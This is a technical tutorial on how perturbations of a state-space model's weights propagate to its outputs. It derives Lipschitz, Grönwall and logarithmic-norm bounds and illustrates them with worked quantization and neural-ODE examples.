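# How small changes in a trained model's weights reach its outputs: Lipschitz and Grönwall bounds for state-space models

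## State-space models and what it means to perturb their weights

A state-space model (SSM) is a sequence model that reads its input one element at a time. At each step, it updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, using the previous state and the current input, then computes its output from the new state. The idea comes from control theory, and the term is broad enough to cover Kalman filters, hidden Markov models and almost any other recurrent process with a latent state, as Gu and Dao (2023) note in *Mamba*. In deep learning, it usually means a narrower family of layers that grew out of a design called S4. These layers use a constant amount of memory however long the input is, and several large language models now combine them with attention layers, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Mamba-3*.

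A trained model's weights usually change after training, for instance when engineers round them to save memory or adjust them for a new task. A feedforward layer applies its weights once to each input, but a recurrent model applies the same weights at every step. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) point out in *Recurrent neural networks* that a change to those weights therefore affects every update of the state. The longer the model's memory, the more of these effects remain when it produces an output.

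In *Quantizing Small-Scale State-Space Models for Edge AI*, for example, Zhao, Torchet and colleagues (2025) trained a 3,850-parameter model to recognise handwritten digits from 784-pixel images, which it read one pixel at a time. It classified 97.2% of the test images correctly. They then rounded one group of weights at a time, without retraining. Accuracy fell little when they rounded the weights that feed the input into the state, or those that read the output from it, to 4 bits. But it fell heavily when they rounded the weights that carry the state from one step to the next to 8 bits.

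A model with a single state variable illustrates why. Let x_t = a·x_{t−1} + u_t, with transition factor a = 0.999, a starting state of zero and an input of 1 at every step. On an 8-bit grid that runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/127, the nearest point to 0.999 is 1, so rounding changes the weight by 0.001. After 10 steps the original model's state is 9.955 and the rounded model's state is 10, a gap of 0.045. After 10,000 steps the original model's state has levelled off just below 1,000 while the rounded model's state has reached 10,000, a gap of 9,000. Changing the weight by the same amount in the other direction, to 0.998, also produces a gap of 0.045 after 10 steps, but after 10,000 steps that gap is 500 and it grows no further.

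### From continuous dynamics to a recurrence

The general continuous model is

x'(t) = f(x(t), u(t), θ),  y(t) = g(x(t), θ),

where x is the hidden state, x' its rate of change, u the input, y the output and θ the weights. Text and digitised sound arrive in separate steps, so a computer runs a discrete counterpart:

x_t = F(x_{t−1}, u_t, θ),  y_t = g(x_t, θ).

Most state-space layers are linear in the state x. They start from x' = Ax + Bu and y = Cx, where A governs how the state evolves on its own, B how the input u enters, and C how the output y depends on the state. Designers usually make A diagonal, so each entry of the state follows its own scalar equation, and one such equation shows most of what matters about the layer.

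A discretisation rule turns the continuous equation into a recurrence. The standard one, zero-order hold, assumes that the input stays constant during each step of length Δ, the timescale. Take x' = λx + βu with λ < 0. Multiplying both sides by e^(−λt) and integrating over one step gives

x_t = e^(λΔ)·x_{t−1} + ((e^(λΔ) − 1)/λ)·β·u_t.

This has the form x_t = a·x_{t−1} + b·u_t, with a = e^(λΔ) and b = (a − 1)β/λ. *TIDES* (2026) does the same derivation for diagonal matrices and steps of unequal length. With λ = −1, β = 1 and Δ = 0.001, the transition factor a is about 0.999 and b is about 0.001. The memory length, 1/(1 − a), is about 1,000 steps.

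Gu and Dao's paper gives zero-order hold, but according to Lahoti and colleagues, the published implementations of Mamba and Mamba-2 keep a = e^(λΔ) and replace b with Δβ, a rule they call exponential-Euler. For λ = −1 and β = 1, the two values of b differ by 0.05% at Δ = 0.001, but at Δ = 1 zero-order hold gives 0.63 and exponential-Euler gives 1. A bound for a deployed model therefore has to use the rule in that model's code.

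It also matters on which side of the discretisation the change occurs. Every negative λ and positive Δ give a transition factor between 0 and 1, so a change in λ that leaves it negative cannot make the layer unstable. Moving λ from −1 to −1.1 in the example shifts a by only 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues rounded the discrete values directly, and there the protection disappears, because the nearest representable value can be 1 or more. (Their transition factors are complex numbers, so the danger is a value on or outside the unit circle.)

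When Δ, A, B and C stay fixed through the sequence, the layer is linear time-invariant. Mamba instead computes Δ, B and C from each input.

### Norms, Lipschitz constants and the size of the state

To compare two models, we need a single number for the size of a difference. The Euclidean norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the maximum norm is its largest entry in absolute value. The operator norm of a matrix, ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A can multiply the norm of a vector, so ‖Ax‖ ≤ ‖A‖·‖x‖ for every x. The operator norm of a diagonal matrix is the largest absolute value on its diagonal under either of these vector norms.

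We write θ̃ for the changed weights and ε = ‖θ − θ̃‖ for the size of the perturbation. The value of ε depends considerably on the choice of norm. If rounding shifts each of 3,850 weights by 0.004, ε is 0.004 in the maximum norm and about 0.25 in the Euclidean norm.

A Lipschitz constant limits how strongly a function reacts to a change in its argument. Perturbation bounds for recurrent models need one for the state and one for the parameters:

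‖f(x, u, θ) − f(x̃, u, θ)‖ ≤ L_x·‖x − x̃‖,

‖f(x, u, θ) − f(x, u, θ̃)‖ ≤ L_θ·‖θ − θ̃‖.

For the linear model L_x is ‖A‖. The parameter constant takes more care. Changing A to Ã and B to B̃, at the same state and input, changes the right-hand side of the equation by

(A − Ã)x + (B − B̃)u,

whose norm is at most ‖A − Ã‖·‖x‖ + ‖B − B̃‖·‖u‖. The effect of an error in A is proportional to the size of the state it multiplies: double the state and the same error does twice the damage. So no finite L_θ holds for all states. One exists only on a limited set. If ‖x‖ ≤ R and ‖u‖ ≤ U, and ε is the sum ‖A − Ã‖ + ‖B − B̃‖, then L_θ is the larger of R and U.

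A bound on the state therefore has to come first. In the scalar recurrence, if |a| < 1, the inputs never exceed U in absolute value and the state starts at zero, then |x_t| ≤ |b|·U/(1 − |a|) at every step. With a = 0.999 and b = U = 1, the bound is 1,000.

In trained language models, a value of R estimated on short sequences could fail on long ones. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) examined the states of a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters on a prompt made only of line breaks. In some heads (parallel parts of a layer), the mean and variance of the state changed sharply once the prompt exceeded the training length. Zhao and colleagues clipped the real and imaginary parts of each state to between −50 and 50, which guarantees a bound but also changes the model.

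The dependence on the state makes a model with long memory more sensitive to changes in the transition factor, even when the model is stable. Zucchet and Orvieto derive the typical size of the state and of its derivative with respect to the transition factor. For uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and b = 1, their formulas give a root-mean-square state of 7.1 when a = 0.99 and 22 when a = 0.999. The root-mean-square derivative rises from about 500 to about 15,800. Making the memory ten times longer therefore makes the state about three times larger and the derivative about thirty-two times larger. Both are larger still when the inputs are positively correlated.

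Since y = Cx, the output gap is at most ‖C‖·‖x − x̃‖ + ‖C − C̃‖·‖x̃‖. The effect of an error in C also scales with the state, but it does not accumulate because the recurrence does not feed it back.

### Four kinds of disturbance

Much of the stability literature concerns changes to inputs or states, and its theorems do not apply directly to changes in weights. The scalar recurrence shows how these cases differ. Let d_t = x̃_t − x_t be the difference between the disturbed and original states, so the gap is e_t = |d_t|. The table uses the earlier example (a = 0.999, b = 1, input 1, starting state zero) with a disturbance of 0.001 in each case, always with the same sign.

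| What changes | How the difference evolves | Gap after 10 steps | Gap after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight a, to 0.998 | d_t = a·d_{t−1} + (ã − a)·x̃_{t−1} | 0.045 | 500 |
| Weight a, to 1 | d_t = a·d_{t−1} + (ã − a)·x̃_{t−1} | 0.045 | 9,000 |
| Every input | d_t = a·d_{t−1} + b·(ũ_t − u_t) | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| Initial state only | d_t = a·d_{t−1} | 0.00099 | 0.00000005 |
| State, by a new error η_t at each step | d_t = a·d_{t−1} + η_t | 0.010 | 1.0 |

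An error in the initial state decays over time. Errors in the inputs, or new errors in the state, accumulate until old errors decay as fast as new ones are added. A changed weight acts on the state, so the error it adds at each step grows as the state grows.

Results about other kinds of error can also be applied to weight changes, because the perturbed model behaves exactly like the original model with an extra error at each step, η_t = (ã − a)·x̃_{t−1} + (b̃ − b)·u_t. A theorem about per-step errors applies once we have a bound on the perturbed state x̃. To use a theorem about errors in the initial state, we also have to treat each η_t as a new initial error and sum all their later effects.

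*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves that small changes to the state and input of a Mamba layer do not grow exponentially. The theorem does not cover changes to the weights, and it allows a deviation that never shrinks. If a changed weight adds such a deviation at every step, the deviations add up, and after 10,000 steps the total can be 10,000 times as large as any one of them.

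Weights can change for several reasons. Rounding replaces each weight with the nearest value that a shorter number format can represent. Fine-tuning changes some or all of the weights by training further on new data. A memory fault flips a stored bit, which may change a single weight by a large amount. Randomness in training, such as the order of the examples, causes two runs of the same procedure to produce different weights.

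Rounding the weights once is a fixed change, whereas rounding the state as the model runs adds a new error at every step. Published accuracy figures often mix the two. When Zhao and colleagues rounded everything together, with the transition weights and the state at 8 bits and the rest at 4 or 6, accuracy fell to 29.4%, but that loss can't be attributed to the weights alone. *Q-S5* (Abreu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the transition weights. With the other settings unchanged, a related model scored 99.3% on the same digit task with those weights at 8 bits and 12.7% with them at 4. But these models were trained with the rounding already active, so the comparison is between two separately trained models, not between one model and its rounded copy.

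### Bounds, sensitivities and measurements

There are three ways to put a number on the effect of a weight change, and on the scalar example they disagree widely.

A worst-case bound is a proved limit on the resulting change that holds for every weight change and every input in a stated set. Suppose the weight a = 0.999 changes by at most 0.001, to ã, and inputs lie between −1 and 1. The difference between the perturbed and original states also satisfies d_t = ã·d_{t−1} + (ã − a)·x_{t−1}, where x is the original state. Because ã is at most 1 and the original state is at most 1,000, each step adds at most 1 to the difference, so the bound after 10,000 steps is 10,000. The true worst case is 9,000, reached with ã = 1 and a constant input, so the looseness of the bound (its ratio to the true worst-case change) is only 1.1. Grönwall's inequality gives the same kind of bound for continuous-time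 models. Such a bound is called a certificate when it is computed from a model's actual weights.

A first-order sensitivity is a derivative multiplied by the size of the change. Zucchet and Orvieto compute the derivative of the state with respect to a, written s_t, from the recurrence s_t = a·s_{t−1} + x_{t−1}. After 10 steps, the sensitivity correctly predicts a gap of 0.045. After 10,000 steps, it predicts a gap of about 1,000 whether a rises or falls, but the true gap is 9,000 if a rises and 500 if it falls. The derivative at a = 0.999 does not reflect the fact that the model stops forgetting at a = 1.

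Measuring the change on particular inputs gives only a lower bound on the worst case. For example, when the two models with a = 0.999 and ã = 1 receive an input that alternates between 1 and −1, the gap between them never exceeds about 0.5. Anyone who ran only that test would conclude that the bound of 10,000 might be loose by a factor of 20,000, even though other inputs could produce a much larger gap.

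In *Quantifying Bounds of Model Gap for Synchronous Generators*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) wrote separate sensitivity equations for a changed initial state and a changed parameter, derived bounds on the sensitivities, and compared them with simulated gaps in a generator model. For a 10% change in mechanical power, the bound tracked the gap in rotor angle closely but was inaccurate for rotor speed, because a single norm covered both variables and the angle dominated it. A textbook estimate of how fast disturbances decay would have made the bounds too large to be useful, so they chose an envelope that suited the system's damped oscillation. They restricted the result to small disturbances because they bounded a derivative.

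## Grönwall's inequality and the general bound

A bound that covers weight changes of any size must limit the gap itself, not only its derivative. This is difficult because the gap affects its own growth. The changed weights push the two models' states apart, and the difference in states then adds to the difference in how the models move. Any direct estimate of the gap at time t therefore contains the gap at all earlier times. Grönwall's inequality turns such an estimate into an explicit bound.

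Thomas Grönwall proved it for constant coefficients in 1919, in a note on how solutions of differential equations vary with a parameter, which is also the problem here. Richard Bellman proved a more general form in 1943. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, α, β and γ are continuous functions and β is never negative. If

γ(t) ≤ α(t) + ∫₀ᵗ β(s)γ(s) ds

for every t in an interval starting at 0, then on the same interval

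γ(t) ≤ α(t) + ∫₀ᵗ α(s)β(s)·exp(∫ₛᵗ β(r) dr) ds.

The proof takes a few lines. Call the integral in the first inequality v(t). Its derivative is βγ, which is at most βα + βv because β is not negative. Multiplying v' − βv ≤ αβ by exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(r) dr) turns the left side into the derivative of v(t)·exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(r) dr). Integrating from 0, where v is zero, gives

v(t) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ α(s)β(s)·exp(∫ₛᵗ β(r) dr) ds,

and the result follows from γ ≤ α + v.

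When α never decreases, a shorter form also holds: γ(t) ≤ α(t)·exp(∫₀ᵗ β(r) dr). Many papers quote only this one, but it is weaker.

### From a change in weights to a gap in states and outputs

Run the original model x' = f(x, u, θ) and the perturbed model x̃' = f(x̃, u, θ̃) on the same input from the same initial state. Adding and subtracting f(x̃, u, θ) splits the difference between their rates of change into two parts:

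f(x, u, θ) − f(x̃, u, θ̃) = [f(x, u, θ) − f(x̃, u, θ)] + [f(x̃, u, θ) − f(x̃, u, θ̃)].

The first bracket compares two states under the same weights, so its norm is at most L_x·e(t), where e(t) = ‖x(t) − x̃(t)‖ is the gap. The second compares two sets of weights at the same state, so its norm is at most L_θ·ε. Integrating from 0 to t gives

e(t) ≤ L_θ·ε·t + L_x·∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds.

Grönwall's inequality applies with γ = e, α(t) = L_θ·ε·t and β = L_x. Integration by parts then produces the general parameter bound:

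e(t) ≤ (L_θ·ε / L_x)·(exp(L_x·t) − 1).

The shorter form of the inequality would have given L_θ·ε·t·exp(L_x·t), which is about L_x·t times as large when L_x·t is well above 1. If the two models also start from different states, the bound gains a term e(0)·exp(L_x·t).

The output y = g(x, θ) needs one more step of the same kind. If G_x and G_θ are the Lipschitz constants of g in the state and in the weights, then

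‖y(t) − ỹ(t)‖ ≤ G_x·e(t) + G_θ·ε.

As with an error in C, the second term does not accumulate.

L_x concerns only changes in state, so we can get it from a theorem about such changes. The weight change enters the bound only through L_θ·ε, the largest error it can add per unit of time.

### What the bound assumes

The derivation used the following assumptions:

- Both models receive the same input and start from the same state, and both solutions exist up to time t.
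- One region of the state space contains both trajectories up to time t.
- L_x holds for every pair of states in that region, at the original weights and for every permitted input.
- L_θ holds for every state in the region, and ε uses the norm for which L_θ was computed.
- If L_x comes from the largest value of ‖∂f/∂x‖, the region is convex, since the argument integrates that derivative along the straight line between the two states. The same goes for L_θ and the line between the two sets of weights.

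The second assumption is the easiest to overlook. With θ = 1, the solution of x' = −x + θx² starting from x(0) = 0.99 decays to zero and stays in the interval from 0 to 1, where L_x = 1 and L_θ = 1. If θ is 1.02 instead, the state grows and passes 1 at t = 0.70, after which the formula with these constants is no longer valid. The state becomes infinite at about t = 4.6, when the formula would still bound the gap by about 2.

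One way to justify the region is to take a tube of radius r around the original trajectory and compute the constants for states inside it. If the resulting bound stays below r up to time T, the perturbed trajectory cannot leave the tube before then. If it did, the distance between the trajectories would equal r at the moment of leaving, but the bound still applies at that moment and is less than r.

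*A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions* (Kapela and Zgliczynski, 2007) automates this kind of check for computer-assisted proofs. At each time step, the algorithm first finds a convex set that contains every possible perturbed trajectory during the step, then bounds the effect of the perturbation. The paper's theorems apply directly to changed parameters, including ones that vary over time, and a fixed change in weights is the simplest case.

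The bound has two versions, which correspond to two ways of splitting the difference. The derivation above used f(x̃, u, θ) as the intermediate term, so L_x has to hold at the original weights and L_θ along the perturbed trajectory. With f(x, u, θ̃) instead, L_θ only has to hold along the original trajectory, which is often easier to bound, but L_x has to hold at the perturbed weights. If those weights are known only to lie within ε of the original ones, L_x has to hold for all weights within that distance.

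### The discrete bound and its three regimes

For a recurrence x_k = F(x_{k−1}, u_k, θ), let a be the Lipschitz constant of F in the state and L_θ its Lipschitz constant in the weights. (In a scalar linear recurrence with a positive transition factor, a is that factor.) The same splitting gives

e_{k+1} ≤ a·e_k + L_θ·ε.

Starting from e_0 = 0 and applying this repeatedly gives e_1 ≤ L_θ·ε, e_2 ≤ (1 + a)·L_θ·ε, and in general

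e_k ≤ L_θ·ε·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1)).

For a < 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − a), so the bound levels off at L_θ·ε/(1 − a) after a few multiples of the memory length. For a = 1, the bound is k·L_θ·ε, which grows linearly. For a > 1, it is L_θ·ε·(a^k − 1)/(a − 1), which grows exponentially. The table, computed with L_θ·ε = 0.001, shows that the three cases differ little at first.

| Factor a | Bound after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
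|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0096 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.0105 | 0.17 | 2,100 |

In the earlier example of a transition factor that changes from 0.999 to 0.998, the original state never exceeds 1,000, so each step adds an error of at most 1. With the perturbed factor, the bound levels off at 1/0.002 = 500, which is exactly the gap that the two models eventually reach. After 10 steps, however, the bound is 9.9, about 200 times the true gap of 0.045, because it uses a state of 1,000 from the first step on, while the actual state has grown only to about 10. Replacing the constant 1,000 with the limit |x_k| ≤ k, which also holds for inputs of at most 1, lowers the bound to about 0.045.

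If the factor differs from step to step, as it does in Mamba, the error from step j reaches step k multiplied by all the factors in between. Whether old errors fade depends on this product, so a single factor above 1 does little harm when the factors around it are well below 1.

### Why a Lipschitz constant misses decay

The discrete bound can level off, but the continuous bound always grows exponentially, even when the influence of past states fades quickly. This is because L_x cannot be negative. For example, L_x = 1 both for x' = −x, where states converge, and for x' = x, where they diverge. A bound that uses only L_x must therefore cover the second case, in which the gap between states grows at a relative rate of 1.

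*Existence of globally attracting solutions for one-dimensional viscous Burgers equation* (2014) uses the equation x' = −x to show that Grönwall's inequality can fail to detect when solutions converge. Over a time h, the inequality bounds the growth of the difference between two solutions by a factor of e^h, which is never below 1, while the difference is actually multiplied by e^(−h).

A discrete Lipschitz constant avoids the problem because it measures a whole step, including the part of the old state that the model keeps. The logarithmic norm carries this idea over to continuous time. For a square matrix A it is

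μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0,

where I is the identity matrix. Under x' = Ax, a very short step of length h multiplies the state by approximately I + hA. So ‖I + hA‖ is the Lipschitz constant of that step, and μ(A) is the rate at which it moves away from 1. For x' = −x the fraction is (|1 − h| − 1)/h = −1, and for x' = x it is +1.

Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii independently introduced the logarithmic norm μ(A) in 1958. Despite its name, it is not a norm, because it can be negative. Kapela and Zgliczynski prove that −‖A‖ ≤ μ(A) ≤ ‖A‖, so replacing the operator norm with μ(A) never makes a bound worse. *Modeling collective behaviors* (2018) attributes the improvement to μ(A)'s dependence on the direction of time, since running x' = −x backwards turns decay into growth, which changes μ(A) but not ‖A‖.

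The value of μ(A) depends on the norm used for the state, and *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line* (2017) lists the common formulas. For the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. For the maximum norm, it is the largest row sum, where each sum adds the diagonal entry to the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For a real diagonal matrix, both formulas give the largest diagonal entry, so in a diagonal state-space layer with real entries, μ is the rate of the slowest-decaying state variable.

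For a linear model with no input, the norm of the state grows at most by the factor exp(μt), and *An elementary approach to splittings of unbounded operators* (2024) notes that μ is the smallest rate for which this holds at all times. (That smallest rate can be positive even for some matrices whose solutions all decay eventually.)

For a nonlinear model, take the logarithmic norm of the matrix of derivatives ∂f/∂x and let μ be its largest value over the region. Karvonen, Bonnabel and colleagues (2018), in *On Stability of a Class of Filters for Non-linear Stochastic Systems*, state the inequality that makes this useful in the Euclidean norm:

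⟨x − x̃, f(x) − f(x̃)⟩ ≤ μ·‖x − x̃‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The left side keeps the sign that a Lipschitz constant discards. It is negative when the dynamics pull the two states towards each other.

Half the derivative of e² is the inner product of x − x̃ with the difference between the two rates of change. Splitting that difference as before gives

½·(e²)' ≤ μ·e² + L_θ·ε·e.

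Dividing by e wherever the gap is not zero leaves e' ≤ μ·e + L_θ·ε. Multiplying by exp(−μt) and integrating then yields

e(t) ≤ L_θ·ε·(exp(μt) − 1)/μ.

Kapela and Zgliczynski prove the same bound for any norm. We cannot replace L_x with a negative μ in the earlier derivation, because it uses the integral form of Grönwall's inequality, which requires β ≥ 0. The differential form starts from a bound on e' itself and allows β to be negative.

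The same three regimes appear in continuous time. The bound levels off at L_θ·ε/|μ| when μ is negative, equals L_θ·ε·t when μ is zero, and grows exponentially when μ is positive. A model with negative μ throughout the region is contracting, and some networks are contracting by construction. The paper on the Burgers equation also gives a version with a time-varying rate, whose integral corresponds to the product of factors in a recurrence.

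### A decaying example and an unstable one

For example, the equation x' = −θx + 1 with x(0) = 0 has the solution x(t) = (1 − e^(−θt))/θ. We compare θ = 1 with θ̃ = 1.01. Both states stay between 0 and 1, so L_θ = 1. The other constants are L_x = 1, μ = −1 and ε = 0.01.

| Time t | True gap | Logarithmic-norm bound | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0063 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.0095 | 0.0099 | 1.5 |
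| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 220 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |

At t = 10 the Lipschitz bound is about 22,000 times the true gap, which makes it useless in practice, since two states between 0 and 1 cannot be more than 1 apart. The logarithmic-norm bound is 1% too large at t = 10. At t = 1 it is 2.4 times the true gap because, as in the discrete case, the state has not yet reached its limit of 1.

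No argument that uses only L_x and L_θ can improve the Lipschitz bound. The equation x' = x − θ has the same constants, L_x = 1 and L_θ = 1. With x(0) = 1 and θ = 1, the state stays at 1. Changing θ to θ̃ = 1.01 makes the state 1.01 − 0.01·e^t, so the gap is 0.01·(e^t − 1). This equals the Lipschitz bound at every t and reaches about 220 at t = 10. Here μ = +1, so the two bounds coincide.

Models that oscillate without decaying lie between these cases. Kapela and Zgliczynski test their method on x' = y, y' = −x, with a disturbance in each equation. The Euclidean logarithmic norm is 0, so the effect of the disturbances grows at most linearly. Their second method bounds each coordinate separately, which ignores the rotation that links them. If neither disturbance exceeds 0.01, the Euclidean bound over a time of 10 is 0.14, and the coordinate-wise bound is 220. A poor choice of norm can therefore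 make the bound as loose as it was without the logarithmic norm.

They also point out that a constant disturbance leaves this oscillator's state bounded, whereas one at the oscillator's own frequency makes it grow without limit. A change in the frequency at first acts like the second kind of disturbance, because the error it adds rotates with the state. If the state moves around a circle of radius 1 and the frequency rises from 1 to 1.01, the gap between the original and changed states at time t is 2·|sin(0.005t)|, and the bound is 0.01t. At t = 100 the gap is 0.96 and the bound is 1.0. At t = 1,000 the bound is 10 but the gap is only 1.9, because it cannot exceed the circle's diameter.

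### How much change a decaying model tolerates

The logarithmic norm also helps to establish the region that the bound requires. Karvonen and colleagues use the rule μ(A + B) ≤ μ(A) + μ(B). Since μ(B) ≤ ‖B‖, a changed matrix Ã satisfies

μ(Ã) ≤ μ(A) + ‖Ã − A‖.

If μ(A) is negative, every change smaller than |μ(A)| leaves it negative. For the linear model x' = Ax + Bu, with inputs of norm at most U and a starting state of zero, the perturbed state then satisfies

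‖x̃(t)‖ ≤ ‖B̃‖·U/(|μ(A)| − ‖Ã − A‖).

We can compute this limit without simulating the perturbed model. Suppose θ in the decaying example may change by up to 0.01 in either direction. The perturbed state cannot exceed 1/0.99, so the gap cannot exceed 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101. Lowering θ to 0.99 produces exactly this gap in the long run, so the final bound is tight for this set of changes.

The guaranteed tolerance is smaller for state variables that decay more slowly. For a state variable with a decay rate of 0.001, the guaranteed tolerance in its entry of A is 0.001, a tenth of the change in this example.

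### The first-order counterpart

A sensitivity follows one trajectory instead of covering a whole region. Wang and colleagues state the equation for s = ∂x/∂θ, the derivative of the state with respect to the weights:

s' = (∂f/∂x)·s + ∂f/∂θ,  s(0) = 0,

with both derivatives of f taken along the original trajectory. It resembles e' ≤ μ·e + L_θ·ε, but it is an equality and contains actual derivatives where the bound has worst-case constants. For the decaying example it reads s' = −s − x, and its solution is s(t) = (1 + t)·e^(−t) − 1. Multiplying by 0.01 predicts a gap of 0.0026 at t = 1 and 0.0100 at t = 10. The first figure agrees with the true gap to within 0.3%, whereas the logarithmic-norm bound was off by a factor of 2.4.

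In exchange, the equation requires f to have continuous derivatives in both the state and the weights, whereas the Lipschitz bound also covers functions with corners, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is only an approximation for small ε, and it holds for only one input. Because s has an entry for every pair of state variable and weight, it also takes a lot of computation and memory in a large model.

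Turning it into a guarantee requires bounding s at every set of weights on the line from θ to θ̃, not only at θ. In the earlier recurrence with a = 0.999 and ã = 1, the derivative at 0.999 gave an estimated gap of 1,000 after 10,000 steps. The derivative at 1 is far larger and gives 50,000, which is a valid upper limit on the true gap of 9,000 for this input but looser than the worst-case bound of 10,000.

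Wang and colleagues bound s without using a logarithmic norm, and their bound still accounts for decay. In their generator models, the matrix ∂f/∂x approaches a constant matrix whose linear equation has decaying solutions. They solve the equation exactly for that constant matrix and apply Grönwall's inequality only to the difference between the two matrices, so only this difference enters the inequality's exponent. The method suits a generator that returns to steady operation after a disturbance, but a language model receives a new token at every step, so its derivatives may not settle.

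### The exact counterpart

For linear models, an exact formula for the gap follows from integration by parts. Hudde, Hutzenthaler and colleagues (2018), in *On the Itô-Alekseev-Gröbner formula for stochastic differential equations*, begin with the scalar case:

e^(at) − e^(bt) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(a(t−s))·(a − b)·e^(bs) ds.

Here a and b are continuous rates, not transition factors. The perturbed model, with rate b, has state e^(bs) at time s. The difference in rates adds an error of (a − b)·e^(bs) per unit of time, which then evolves under the original model for the remaining time t − s. The integral adds up these contributions.

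The Alekseev–Gröbner formula extends this to nonlinear models. Let Φ(T, s) be the derivative of the original model's state at time T with respect to its state at time s, when it restarts at time s from the perturbed state x̃(s). Then

x(T) − x̃(T) = ∫₀ᵀ Φ(T, s)·[f(x̃(s), u(s), θ) − f(x̃(s), u(s), θ̃)] ds.

Unlike the sensitivity equation, this formula holds for weight changes of any size. *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Pattathil, 2018) gives it for an equation x' = f and its perturbation x' = f + g. This covers a change of weights if g is the change in f that the new weights cause. The paper requires f to have continuous derivatives in the state but g only to be continuous, so the formula does not need a derivative with respect to the weights.

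The formula needs the perturbed trajectory and Φ for every starting time s, which means solving the linearised equation of the original model from every point along that trajectory. It is no help in computing a particular gap, because anyone who has both trajectories can subtract them. It is useful for proofs because one can estimate Φ and the bracket separately, using whatever information is available. Hudde and colleagues note that nearly all published perturbation estimates for stochastic equations assume a one-sided condition like the one behind the logarithmic norm. The formula does not require this condition, which many equations of interest violate. Hudde and colleagues also prove a version for a function of the state, which gives the exact change in the output when the output weights stay fixed.

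In the decaying example, Φ(T, s) is e^(−(T−s)) and the bracket is 0.01·x̃(s). Replacing x̃(s) with its upper limit of 1 gives the logarithmic-norm bound, 0.01·(1 − e^(−T)). The general bound replaces Φ with exp(μ(T − s)) and the bracket with L_θ·ε. Both replacements keep the size of each contribution but drop its direction. For the oscillator with the changed frequency, the contributions from different times rotate slowly relative to one another. By t = 628 they have cancelled completely and the two models are back in phase, but the bound has risen to 6.3.

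## Neural differential equations: parameter sensitivity as a route to generalization bounds

The general parameter bound limits how far a model's outputs can move when its weights change. Learning theory uses such bounds to limit the generalization gap, which is a model's average loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data. If nearby weights give nearly equal outputs, an infinite family of models can be treated almost like a finite list, which is easy to handle statistically. The resulting bounds are still too large to certify the error of trained networks, but one has been used as a penalty during training.

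The argument is simplest for a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a network that takes its input as the starting state of a differential equation and reads its output from the state at a fixed later time. Unlike a state-space model, it receives no further input along the way. Marion (2023), in *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks*, studies the equation

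dH_t = Σ θ_i(t)·f_i(H_t) dt for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, with H_0 = x,

where x is the input, H_1 is the output, f_1, …, f_m are fixed functions and the weights θ_i may vary with time. The common neural ODE dH = Wσ(H)dt, where σ is an activation function that acts on each entry separately, has this form, with one θ_i for each entry of the matrix W. The assumptions are:

- Inputs have norm at most R_X and targets have norm at most R_Y.
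- Every f_i has Lipschitz constant K_f, and its norm is at most M on the permitted inputs.
- The sum of the |θ_i(t)| never exceeds R_Θ.
- Each θ_i changes at a rate of at most K_Θ, so K_Θ = 0 means constant weights.

Let ε be the largest value that Σ|θ_i(t) − θ̃_i(t)| takes over time. Proposition 2 of the paper then limits the change in the output to

2MK_fR_Θ·exp(2K_fR_Θ)·ε.

This result is already about changes in the weights, so it needs no conversion. In the notation of the general bound, L_x is K_fR_Θ, and L_θ is the largest norm that any f_i reaches along the trajectory.

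### Checking the constant

The formula cannot hold for every K_f > 0. It tends to zero as K_f does, but a model's output still depends on its weights when the functions f_i hardly depend on the state. For example, if m = 1 and f = 1 everywhere, a constant weight θ gives H_1 = x + θ. This f satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any K_f. With K_f = 0.1 and R_Θ = 1, lowering θ from 1 to 0.9 changes the output by 0.1, but the formula gives a bound of only 0.024.

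The last step of Marion's proof, in the appendix, uses the missing condition that K_f ≥ 1 and R_Θ ≥ 1. If either is below 1, one can raise it to 1 before applying the formula, since a function with Lipschitz constant 0.1, for example, also satisfies the definition with constant 1.

Even then the constant is loose. The proof uses the shorter, weaker form of Grönwall's inequality, and it applies the largest value that f_i can reach at any time as if f_i had that value from the start. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, avoids both losses. Let r(t) be the distance from H_t to the starting state. Since ‖f_i(H_t)‖ ≤ M + K_f·r(t), we have r' ≤ R_Θ(M + K_f·r), and the differential form of Grönwall's inequality gives

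‖f_i(H_t)‖ ≤ M·exp(K_fR_Θt).

The gap e between the two models then satisfies

e' ≤ K_fR_Θ·e + ε·M·exp(K_fR_Θt).

Multiplying by exp(−K_fR_Θt) and integrating gives e(t) ≤ ε·M·t·exp(K_fR_Θt), so at t = 1 the output changes by at most M·exp(K_fR_Θ)·ε. This bound holds without a lower limit on K_f or R_Θ, and it correctly reduces to M·ε when the f_i are constant.

The sharper constant cannot be reduced in general, as the example dH = θH dt with |x| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ 1 shows. Here K_f, M and R_Θ all equal 1, and the output is x·exp(θ). The paper's formula gives a constant of 14.8, while the sharper constant is 2.7. Moving θ from 1 to 0.99 at x = 1 changes the output by 0.02705. The paper's constant bounds this change by 0.148, and the sharper one bounds it by 0.02718. The paper's constant is larger by a factor of 2K_fR_Θ·exp(K_fR_Θ), which is 5.4 here and about 1,500 when K_fR_Θ = 5.

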